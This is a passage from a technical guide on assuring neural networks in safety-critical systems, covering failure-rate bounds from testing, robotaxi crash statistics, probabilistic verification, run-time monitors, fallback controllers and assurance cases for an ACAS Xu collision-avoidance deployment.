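| Rate no higher than for humans, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below that of humans | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A short record without accidents is therefore weak evidence of safety. The Straits Times' *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S’pore roads* (2026) reports that Singapore's self-driving vehicles drove 189,300 kilometres in nine months without an injury accident. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 25 injury accidents per million miles, nearly seven times the rate for human drivers in the American cities discussed next. The record also depends partly on safety operators, whom some of the vehicles carry. When one vehicle turned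 towards a pedestrian that autumn, its operator helped it brake and steer away.

The largest record discussed here comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, which publishes its figures on its *Waymo Safety Impact* page. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
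|---|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo takes its own crash counts from the reports it must file with the federal road safety agency and the human crash counts from police records. It counts crashes no matter who caused them, leaves out freeways, and weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the difference would still be 74%.

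The serious-injury rate is also well below the human benchmark, even allowing for the small number of crashes. The published rates imply three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. With three events, the upper bound is 7.8 divided by 271.3 million miles, or 0.03 per million, about a seventh of the benchmark. Deaths are too rare for a useful comparison, since human drivers would have caused about three over this distance at the 2013 national rate. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

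An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans. Clubic reports that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis.

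Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that critics dispute what these figures show. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, thinks that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other critics object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. This is a good objection to claims about the driving software, but it matters less to a city deciding whether to allow the service, since the taxis would replace trips made by the average fleet.

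Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that aggregate safety figures can serve as public relations and understate unusual cases and minor incidents. Waymo's freeway incidents in late 2026 support his point. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that California banned the company from the state's freeways in November after Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), the company listed eleven incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. A crash count would omit these incidents, and Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways.

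### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three relies on independent trials, a fixed operating distribution, and tests drawn from that distribution. In an open environment, a team can't assume that any of these conditions holds.

Trials are often not fully independent. Suppose a team collects 30,000 images on 300 drives, and each drive has its own weather, light and route. If the network handles either all the images from a drive correctly or none of them, the team has only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%. A fleet has a similar problem because every car runs the same software. AutoSpies describes three Waymo cars entering the same construction zone. Counting these as three independent failures would overstate the evidence about other construction zones.

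A network's failure rate can change with the operating distribution even if the network stays the same. In the ACAS Xu simulations by Bak and Tran, nearly all the collisions happened in level encounters. Their results imply 1.6 collisions per 10 million encounters if 1% of real encounters are level, and 57 if half are.

If such a change makes no input more than r times as frequent as it was in the tests, the failure rate can't rise by more than a factor of r. With r = 5, a bound of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 2,000. Corsi and colleagues use the same reasoning for their robot controller when they multiply by d, the concentration of its real inputs. The method fails for inputs that never occurred in the tests, because no finite r covers an increase from zero. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) points out that it hardly ever snows in Waymo's five areas, so the company's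 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about snow.

Crash rates also varied by site in the IIHS study. Across all the areas studied, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers, but in Austin it was 4% above. The Austin figure may come from relatively few miles, and it includes minor crashes. Waymo's later data, from 21 million miles in Austin, show 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. These results can all be correct, since they cover different periods and kinds of crash. But the overall 68% reduction would have been a very poor predictor of Austin's crash rate during the IIHS study period.

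The human benchmark also varies by city, from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. A team that moves a system to a new city therefore needs new data on both the system and the human drivers there.

### Weighting proofs by frequency

Probabilistic verification combines proof with an operating distribution. A verifier proves the property on some regions of the input space and proves that it fails everywhere on others. The team then adds up the probability of real inputs falling in each region:

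proved safe ≤ probability of a correct output ≤ 1 − proved unsafe.

We can bound the failure rate using the earlier proof that y ≤ 0.8 whenever both inputs lie between 0.1 and 0.9. If both inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, each falls outside that range only if it is more than four standard deviations from the centre. The chance that at least one does so is 0.013%, so the network fails on at most 0.013% of inputs. The true rate is far lower, and proofs on more boxes would bring the bound closer to it.

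*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this for inputs that follow bell curves. Its method runs the network on sample inputs and keeps mostly those whose outputs are close to breaking the constraint. It builds a decision tree from these samples to divide the input space into boxes, then uses CROWN to try to prove each box entirely safe or entirely unsafe. It then splits the undecided box that an input is most likely to fall in, and repeats.

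On nine ACAS Xu networks, Li and colleagues' method left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability for property 2 undecided after 47 to 386 seconds. An older tool, ProbStar, left 4.6% to 12.0% undecided, and simple splitting in half didn't finish within two hours. For network 3_1, the method placed the probability of a correct output between 92.3% and 97.2%, so the probability of failure is at least 2.8%. The method works less well on networks with more inputs, and it left between 8% and 65% undecided on a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs.

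These bounds are far too loose to approve an aircraft system. Li and colleagues also describe a failure as the "clear of conflict" advisory having the lowest score, while the original property 2 forbids it from having the highest. A different sign convention may explain this, but anyone who uses the numbers should check first. The bell curves are also a limitation, because they suit sensor noise around a known situation better than the full variety of air traffic.

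The regions that verification leaves undecided are a good place for testing. If 5% of inputs in real use fall in these regions, and the network passes 30,000 trials drawn from them as often as they occur in use, then we can be 95% confident that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000 inputs there. The regions therefore add at most 0.05 × 1/10,000, or 5 in a million, to the overall failure rate. Because this part rests on testing, the bound on the overall rate holds with 95% confidence but is not proven.

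A team can also estimate the failure rate without a formula for the whole distribution. Reliability engineers divide real use into classes, such as types of encounter, and call the list of how often each class occurs an *operational profile*. The overall failure rate is the sum of each class's frequency times its failure rate. Classes in which the network is proved safe add nothing to this sum, and tests bound the failure rates of the others.

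Suppose 95% of encounters are ordinary and 5% are unusual, and a system passes 9,000 ordinary trials and 1,000 unusual ones. To be 95% confident in both bounds at once, the team needs 97.5% confidence in each, which changes the 3 in the rule of three to 3.7. The overall bound is

0.95 × 3.7/9,000 + 0.05 × 3.7/1,000 ≈ 0.0006.

Ten thousand trials drawn directly from real use would give a smaller upper bound on the failure rate, 0.0003. But if the share of unusual encounters later rises to 50%, the team with a profile can recalculate its bound and get about 0.002. The team that sampled directly from real use has to start testing again unless it recorded which trials were unusual. The recalculation assumes that the encounters within each class stay the same, and it can't cover a class that nobody listed.

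### Starting from prior confidence

Bayesian inference lets a team use what it believed before testing, such as its trust in the design or confidence from an existing proof. It usually requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few teams could justify. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial belief and assumes the worst about whatever that belief leaves unspecified.

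Suppose that before any tests, the team has confidence θ that the network never fails under the stated conditions. If it does fail, its failure rate is an unknown x. After n failure-free trials, the expected failure rate is

(1 − θ) x (1 − x)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ).

A very small x adds little to the expected failure rate, and a large x would probably have caused a failure during the tests, so the expected rate is highest for some x in between. For θ = 0.9, that x is about 1/n. After 30,000 failure-free trials, the expected failure rate is at most 1.3 in a million for θ = 0.9, 9 in a million for θ = 0.5, and 88 in a million for θ = 0.01. These are averages over what the team believes, so they aren't directly comparable with the 95% bound of 100 in a million.

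Most of the improvement comes from θ, the confidence that the network never fails, so reviewers should focus on it. A θ of 90% may be reasonable for a small network with a proof, where the remaining doubts concern bugs in the verifier or mistakes in the specification. For a camera network in an open environment, even 1% would be very hard to defend. The team also has to choose θ before it sees the test results.

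### A calculation in three parts

A team can now combine its proofs, its test results and a worst-case assumption about the remaining inputs into one bound on the failure rate. Suppose 90% of real inputs fall in the verified domain. Another 9.9% fall outside it but within the ODD, and the network has passed 30,000 trials on inputs drawn from this group. The last 0.1% fall outside the ODD, and the team assumes that the network fails on all of them.

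| Inputs | Share | Highest failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Tested only | 9.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00001 |
| Outside the ODD | 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.00101 |

The bound is about 1 in 1,000, and 99% of it comes from inputs outside the ODD, so running ten times as many tests would lower it by less than 1%. The proof also makes little difference. Without it, 30,000 trials drawn from the whole ODD would give a bound of about 1,100 in a million instead of 1,010. The proof matters much more if inputs from outside the ODD are very rare. If they made up one in a million inputs, the bound would be about 11 in a million with the proof and 101 in a million without it.

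Assuming that every input outside the ODD causes a failure is pessimistic, because the network will handle some of them correctly and a monitor could catch others. But the team has no evidence yet that would justify a lower estimate.

Whether a bound per input is acceptable also depends on how often the system makes decisions. A bound of 1 in 1,000 inputs may be acceptable for a system that makes a few decisions a day. ACAS Xu makes 3,600 an hour, so the same bound allows an average of 3.6 wrong advisories per hour. Not every wrong advisory leads to a collision, but the team would need a closed-loop analysis to show how many do.

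All three shares are estimates, and the smallest affects the total bound most. If the team found 10 inputs outside the ODD among 10,000 independent recorded ones, the 95% interval for their share runs from 0.05% to 0.18%, so the total bound could be between about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 540. This interval accounts only for sampling error. The team chose where and when to record, and at a new site the share might be 1%, which would raise the bound to 1 in 100. The team may also fail to recognise an unusual input in its recordings, especially if the sensors don't measure what makes it unusual.

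If the tested share were 20% instead of 9.9%, it would still contribute only 0.00002 to the failure rate. A mistake in the proved part could matter much more, because the zero in the table holds only if the property is correct, the verifier is sound and the program matches the model. A simple precaution is to test the verified domain too. After 30,000 trials there without a failure, that domain contributes at most 0.00009 with 95% confidence, even if the proof is worthless.

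## Detecting inputs outside the verified domain during operation

In the three-part calculation, 99% of the bound on the failure rate comes from inputs outside the ODD, because the team assumes the network fails on all of them. A *run-time monitor* can lower that bound by checking the network's inputs, internal values or outputs during operation and handing control to a fallback when a check fails.

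### What a monitor can check

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) groups monitors by what they detect. Some detect operating conditions that the engineers didn't design for. Others detect inputs that differ from the training data (*out-of-distribution* inputs). The rest detect signs that the network's output is wrong.

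| Question | What the monitor examines | A problem it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the input lie in the verified ranges? | Sensor readings | A faulty sensor reports 1,200 ft/s for an intruder flying at 1,300 |
| Does it resemble the training data? | The input as a whole | The network misreads an ordinary image |
| Is this output wrong or dangerous? | Internal values and outputs | An error that looks plausible and stays the same |

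The simplest monitor is a range check. The rounded ACAS Xu system has a safety proof only for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, so the monitor only has to compare the speed with those two limits. If the speed sensor can be wrong by 5 feet per second, the monitor should hand over control when the measured speed is outside 1,005 to 1,195. But a range check covers only what the system measures. Dario and colleagues tested monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their ODD requires clear daylight, but their monitor could check only the aircraft's position and attitude, because the images came without weather data.

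Pixel ranges reveal little about whether an image is normal, so a monitor for images has to learn what is normal from the training images. In the runway test, the monitor measures four properties of each image, including its brightness and amount of edge detail, and rejects a new image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. If the limit on each property rejects 1% of images, the four limits together can reject up to 4%, even when the new images come from the same distribution as the training images.

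Other methods measure how far an input is from the training data, usually using the network's internal values. The Mahalanobis distance measures this in standard deviations from the average, adjusted for correlations between the values. Suppose two internal values each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The point (2, 2) then has a distance of 2.1, while (2, −2) has a distance of 8.9, because the two values rarely move in opposite directions.

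The network's own confidence is easier to obtain. A classifier converts its scores z₁, z₂, … into shares that add up to 1,

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …),

and the monitor rejects an input if the largest share is below a threshold. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 94%. Unfortunately, confidence can be highest where the network knows least. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so if an input keeps moving in one direction, it eventually stays on one piece, where the gaps between the scores usually keep growing. If the scores double to 8, 2 and 0, the confidence rises to 99.7%.

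Activation monitors record how the hidden units behave on the training data. If the network y = |x₁ − x₂| was trained only on inputs from the half of the unit square where x₁ is larger, h₁ was always positive and h₂ always 0 on the training data. An input where x₂ is larger reverses this pattern and triggers an alarm. The input (3, 0) lies outside the square but produces the same pattern as the training inputs, so a monitor that records only patterns accepts it. A monitor that also records each unit's range rejects it, because h₁ never exceeded 1 in training. The motorway proof for Audi's network relies on a monitor of this second type.

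An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task, and the monitor rejects an input when they disagree. The monitor can't detect a mistake that all the networks make, and it needs memory for every network. Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) report in *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* that a single copy of OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, takes up about 14 gigabytes. That approaches or exceeds the memory some robot computers have available.

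Output checks test whether a result is physically possible. An aircraft landing at 140 knots covers about 7 metres in a tenth of a second, so if its estimated distance to the runway drops by 200 metres in that time, at least one estimate is wrong. An estimate that is always 100 metres too long passes this check. Sometimes a monitor can check the output constraint itself. If the constraint is y ≤ 0.8, for example, the monitor rejects only the inputs that violate it, whereas an input range check also rejects many good ones. Engineers should check the constraint directly wherever it involves only quantities available to the system.

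### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Many researchers evaluate monitors by how well they separate familiar from unfamiliar data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should instead catch the network's errors, some of which occur on familiar inputs. To show how much this matters, they simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, which is easy in an experiment because the source of each image is known. They combined each of three familiar image sets with nine unfamiliar sets and ran two networks on every combination.

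When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It missed more when the researchers changed the brightness or sharpness of familiar images, or altered them to make the network misclassify them. It also rejected many correct answers. At twice the normal brightness, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, so a detector that rejects all the brightened images discards about four correct answers for every error it catches.

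Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should evaluate monitors by the errors they catch. That is the right test for everyday errors, but a team can count only the errors in its own test data, and it has no data for conditions it hasn't met. An alarm about an unfamiliar input is useful even when the output turns out to be correct, because the team's tests gave it no reason to expect a correct output. This is an argument for using both kinds of monitor, as Dario and colleagues do.

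Their results show that such monitors are far from solving the problem. They ran the runway network on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways it hadn't seen before. They counted an output as wrong if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. The table gives shares of all images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
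|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Without monitors, the network is wrong on 20.2% of images. The three monitors together catch almost half of these errors, or 9.7 percentage points, but they reject 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would already catch 8.2 points. The network is still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accept. The monitor of internal values does best, catching almost twice as many errors as random rejection would.

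The comparison is a little unfair to the position monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the landing path even when the network is right. The researchers also chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, and they say these monitors reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use.

On damaged images, the results depended heavily on the type of damage, so a single detection rate for "unusual images" would mean very little. The image-property monitor rejected 99.8% of images with a small amount of random noise, although the network was right on 68% of them. The network was wrong on 38.6% of images with a moderate frosted-glass blur, but the monitor rejected only 19% of all the blurred images and caught less than a sixth of the errors.

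### Learning what is unfamiliar from familiar examples

Better monitors may improve these figures, but detection also has a theoretical limit. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under several sets of conditions, no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from training data that contain only familiar ones.

Suppose the training inputs are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the system then receives 0.55. Every number between 0 and 1 could be familiar, with 0.55 just missing from the training data, or 0.55 could belong to a new kind of input. Both explanations fit the training data equally well, so no calculation on that data can decide between them. Collecting more data narrows the gaps between training inputs but can't eliminate them.

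The result is clearest when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, since the same input can then be either. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), covers inputs that don't overlap. It proves that, for detectors built from standard fully connected networks, learning is possible in general only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but a detector may need about as many training images as there are possible images. Fang, Li and colleagues advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

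Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that detection becomes learnable under reasonable extra assumptions. They prove that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs isn't enough, even if the detector may use as many examples as each case requires. But if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from every familiar one, the detector can follow a simple rule, accepting an input only if it is within that distance of a training example. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable if the inputs have a sufficiently smooth distribution.

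This explains why detectors often do well in benchmarks, where the unfamiliar images may come from a different collection. Those results are less reassuring for an outdoor camera, because fog thickens gradually and no gap separates the mist in the network's training images from the fog that makes it fail. The rule also needs a lot of data. For five inputs scaled to between 0 and 1 and a distance of 0.1, a team could ensure that every possible input is within that distance of a training example by dividing the domain into 6.4 million cells and collecting one example in each.

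None of these theorems limits a range check on the verified domain, because the engineer wrote down the domain's boundary and the monitor doesn't have to learn it. This is a practical reason to prefer properties defined on measurable quantities, even if a property defined on images would describe the hazard more directly.

### How often an alarm is real

Suppose 0.1% of inputs come from outside the verified domain, and the monitor detects 95% of them but raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are from outside, and the monitor detects 950 of them. It also raises 9,990 false alarms on the other 999,000. Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

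On ACAS Xu, with one input per second, such a monitor would raise about 39 alarms an hour, 36 of them false. A pilot who had to respond to each one would soon stop taking them seriously. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1%. Raising the detection rate would barely help, since even with perfect detection only 9.1% of alarms would be real.

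Designers can require three alarms in a row before the system reacts. If false alarms were independent, only one in a million sets of three inputs would trigger a reaction. In practice, low sun or a dirty lens can cause a long run of false alarms. Waiting for the third alarm also takes two seconds, during which two fast aircraft flying toward each other get about 4,000 feet closer.

### The risk calculation with a monitor

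We can add this monitor to the three-part calculation. We assume for now that the fallback is always safe, so a detected input can't cause a failure.

| Inputs | Share | Highest failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Tested only | 9.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00001 |
| Outside the ODD, detected | 0.095% | 0 | 0 |
| Outside the ODD, missed | 0.005% | 1 | 0.00005 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.00006 |

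The bound falls from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 17,000. The calculation doesn't require the monitor's mistakes to be independent of the network's, because it assumes the network fails on every input the monitor misses.

The bound holds only if the detection rate is right. By the rule of three, a team can claim a detection rate of at least 95% after the monitor has caught 60 out of 60 independent inputs from outside the ODD. If 0.1% of inputs are outside the ODD, finding 60 of them takes about 60,000 independent recordings, and the result applies only to the kinds of input in those recordings. If all the outside inputs were like the blurred runway images, of which the monitor rejected 19%, the bound would be 0.0008, only slightly better than with no monitor.

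The fallback also has to be much safer than one might expect, because false alarms put it in control far more often than real ones do. In this example, it takes over for 1.1% of inputs. If it fails on 1 in 100 of those, it adds 0.00011 to the bound, nearly tripling it. If it fails on more than about 9% of them, the bound is worse than without a monitor. In this calculation, only real alarms prevent a failure, so the break-even failure rate matches the share of alarms that are real.

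### Switching to a fallback

Control engineers often use the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simple one they trust and adds a switch that chooses between them. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 covers a similar arrangement, called *run-time assurance*. When the complex controller is a neural network, the safety argument depends on the switch and the simple controller, so nobody has to verify the network.

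The engineer has to find the states from which the fallback can keep the system safe, and prove that the switch always acts before the system leaves them. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Braking alone takes 40 metres. But if the switch checks the distance every 0.1 seconds and the brakes need another 0.5 seconds to respond, the network might first accelerate the car for 0.6 seconds as hard as the engine allows, say at 3 metres per second squared. The car then covers 12.5 metres, reaches 21.8 metres per second and needs 47.5 more metres to stop. The switch therefore has to act when the obstacle is still just over 60 metres away. This distance depends on the engine and the brakes but not on the network's weights.

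The distance measurement has to be reliable. If the switch gets it from the camera network it is supposed to guard, one error can disable both. The switch also has to work when the network's computer freezes, which is a good reason to run it on separate hardware. The engineer also has to check what happens when control passes back and forth between the network and the fallback. VerticalCAS showed that reversing a manoeuvre at the wrong moment can be dangerous, and two controllers that are each safe alone can cause the same problem by taking turns. Requiring the fallback to keep control for a minimum time reduces this risk.

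A car often has an easy fallback because it can stop, and once stopped it needs no further decisions. However, stopping in a tunnel or on a level crossing creates a new hazard. An aeroplane needs forward speed to stay in the air, so its fallback has to keep flying, avoid other traffic and eventually land, which can take hours. A drone with rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs low. If the runway network fails during an approach, the aircraft can climb away without using the camera. To land, it still needs a pilot who can see the runway or another way to locate it.

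For ACAS Xu, the fallback must itself be a collision-avoidance system. The original lookup table is the natural candidate, but an aircraft with enough memory for the table may not need the networks. A fallback that uses less memory, such as a fixed rule for turning away, would need its own closed-loop proof.

### Shielding only where the proof stops

A shield intervenes less than a fallback controller because it replaces only the network's unsafe actions. Checking every action can take far more computing time than running the network. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a verifier to identify where the shield is unnecessary.

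Their method uses ε-ProVe, the sampling tool described earlier, to divide the input domain into boxes that are probably safe and boxes that are not. A sound and complete verifier, Marabou, then checks every box in the "safe" group and moves it to the other group if it finds a counterexample. In one task this left about 60,000 unsafe boxes, and searching them all at every step would use up much of the time saved, so the method merges them into fewer, larger boxes. The merged boxes include some safe inputs, which makes the shield run more often than necessary, but they still include every unsafe one.

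The researchers tested this on two navigation tasks, with five trained networks for each. The table gives the share of steps on which the shield ran and the computing time relative to using no shield.

| Task | Shield always on | Shield only in uncertified regions |
|---|---|---|
| Particle World, a simple two-dimensional task | 100% of steps, 31 to 40 times as long | 29% to 45% of steps, 13 to 22 times as long |
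| Mapless Navigation, a robot with only local sensors | 100% of steps, 4.4 to 4.8 times as long | 1% to 62% of steps, 1.5 to 3.6 times as long |

Verification for Particle World took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per network, but a team has to do it only once. For Mapless Navigation, the researchers skipped Marabou to save time, so those results have only ε-ProVe's statistical guarantee. The savings are averages, and a robot with a fixed deadline for each decision still needs a computer fast enough for the steps on which the shield runs. The method therefore reduces energy use more reliably than it reduces the hardware a robot needs.

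The Particle World networks also show why the shield was useful. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but the verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. In later runs without a shield, their collision rates were between 0.21% and 0.62%, low enough that 100 trials would usually include no collisions.

A shield can keep a robot safe but prevent it from completing its task, because the safe replacement action may not help with the task. The 2026 robot controller by Corsi and colleagues, which has a small verified network, uses the same kind of selective shield. In one indoor version, the shield replaced only 1.13% of actions, but the task completion rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. In the other three versions, the rate fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

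On a physical robot, the controller completed 61.1% of its runs both with and without the shield. It collided in 27.8% of runs without the shield and in none of the 18 runs with it. With only 18 runs, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate with the shield is still 15%.

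## Making the deployment decision

By this stage, a team may have a proof about one function, a comparison of outputs on one computer, a record of failure-free trials and a monitor with an estimated detection rate. None of these alone is enough to decide whether the aircraft may fly, so engineers in safety-critical industries combine such results in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

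### Claims, arguments, evidence and rebuttals

An assurance case starts with a claim about the whole system. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones and includes the reasons why they would establish it if they were all true. Evidence, such as a verdict or a test record, supports the smallest claims. A *rebuttal* is a reason to doubt a claim even though the evidence for it is genuine.

For example, a team might claim that its deployed program, which runs the network y = |x₁ − x₂|, never outputs more than 0.8. The team proves that y ≤ 0.8 when both inputs lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The argument also requires that the network never receive any other input, which a range check supports. A reviewer then points out that the program rounds its inputs after the check, which can push the output slightly above 0.8. The team narrows the permitted range to leave a margin for rounding, and the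 claim holds again.

Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate shapes for claims, reasoning steps, evidence and assumptions. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier case in this notation for an ACAS Xu controller that, like a Safety Net, combines networks with a lookup table. The case treats the original table as the specification, so checking that the controller matches the table everywhere counts as a complete test of the requirements. A critic can easily see that the case depends on the table being correct.

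Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York wrote *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, known as AMLAS, for the part of the case that concerns a trained model. It has six stages:

1. Take the safety requirements from an analysis of the whole system and decide which of them the network must meet.
2. Restate those requirements in terms of the network's inputs and outputs.
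3. Show that the training and test data suit the requirements.
4. Train the network and justify the choice of model.
5. Test the network, or prove properties of it, against the requirements from stage 2.
6. Integrate it and show that the requirements still hold in the system.

Each stage has a template argument for the team to fill in, and after a failure the team may have to return to an earlier stage. The first stage matters most for anyone who relies on proofs. For the vehicle that swung ever wider around its line, there was a correct proof that it never steers away from the line. That proof would pass stage 5, and only a stage 1 requirement about the vehicle's path would reveal the problem.

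### A worked case for collision avoidance

Suppose a team wants to install the ACAS Xu research networks on an unmanned aircraft that flies near other aircraft. The table uses published results where they exist, and the team would have to produce the rest.

| Claim | Evidence | Scope | What stays unproved | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network never advises "clear of conflict" when a head-on intruder is very close | Property 3 holds on 42 networks | About 1 in 40 million of the input domain | That any turn still helps by then | Give this claim no weight in the collision argument |
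| The aircraft avoids collisions | Bak and Tran's closed-loop proof | Rounded inputs, ownship at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, an intruder that flies straight, perfect sensors, instant turns | Turning intruders, sensor noise, slow banking, close passes between the one-second checks | Install the rounding step; fly only among aircraft that hold their course |
| The program gives the advisories used in the proof | The team runs the device on every rounded input in the proof | One frozen program on one processor model | Hardware faults in flight | Check the program's hash at every start |
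| The network has control only at the proved speeds | A range check at 1,005 to 1,195 ft/s | Speed errors of up to 5 ft/s | A sensor that fails but gives plausible readings | Fit a second, independent speed sensor |
| The fallback is safe at all other speeds | None yet | None | Everything | No flight near other traffic |
| Collisions are rare enough in real traffic | Simulated encounters | The simulator's mix of encounters | Whether real traffic has the same mix | Record traffic in the intended airspace first |

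The third row is stronger than it would be for most networks, because the team can compare the device with the proof on every rounded input and doesn't need an error margin.

A condition is only useful if someone can enforce it. The operator can enforce a speed limit but can't make other operators' aircraft fly straight, so the condition in the second row can't be relied on in shared airspace. The fifth row alone would block approval.

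Small doubts also add up. If each of six necessary claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 26% if the doubts are independent, and it can be as high as 30% if they aren't. A longer proof of the second claim would do little to reduce the doubt about the other five.

The team can now choose among four outcomes.

Deploying the networks as proposed would require the collision claim to hold at every speed the aircraft flies. Bak and Tran found collisions in the original networks at ownship speeds up to 964 feet per second, so the claim is false.

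**The team could deploy in a narrower domain.** Flying only at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second would exclude almost every civil aircraft at cruising height, because even the lower speed is supersonic in the cold air above about 29,000 feet. Nobody flies that fast near an airport either. A more useful restriction comes from Bak and Tran's other proof, which covers an ownship at 200 feet per second and an intruder at 185. On a closed test range, one operator can control both aircraft, fix their speeds and keep the intruder flying straight. That might justify demonstration flights, once the team has dealt with noise and turning delay, but not a delivery service.

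Treating a network's output as advice that a human can reject lowers the risk when the human has time to check it and a separate way of doing so. Otherwise, a pilot can only follow the advisory or ignore it. An intruder aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second covers the system's whole range of 60,760 feet in 25 seconds, and the pilot may have no other information about it. The proof for VerticalCAS also failed when a delay of up to 3 seconds was allowed.

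The table supports **rejecting** the network for shared airspace. The team should record which rows led to the rejection, because those rows show what would change the decision. In this case, it would take a proof that covers intruders that turn, and a fallback supported by its own evidence.

### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation authorities classify functions by the harm that a failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety), and ask for more evidence when the potential harm is greater. For ordinary software, part of the evidence is structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that an inspector can learn almost nothing about a neural network from this measure. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree,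 so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for *learning assurance*. The developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The network must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance and cope with new and disturbed inputs. Christensen and colleagues write that EASA's guidelines require 100% correct outputs over the grid, but elsewhere they say Safety Nets exceed EASA's requirements. The second statement fits EASA's definition better, since the specified level of performance can be below 100%.

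EASA organises the work as a W. Traditional development follows a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe how EASA and the avionics company Daedalean added the learning steps in the middle:

1. The team sets the requirements and prepares separate data for training, validation and testing.
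2. It chooses the metrics and candidate models, trains them, and evaluates the selected model on the test data.
3. It converts the model for the aircraft's hardware and verifies the converted version, including its running time and memory use.
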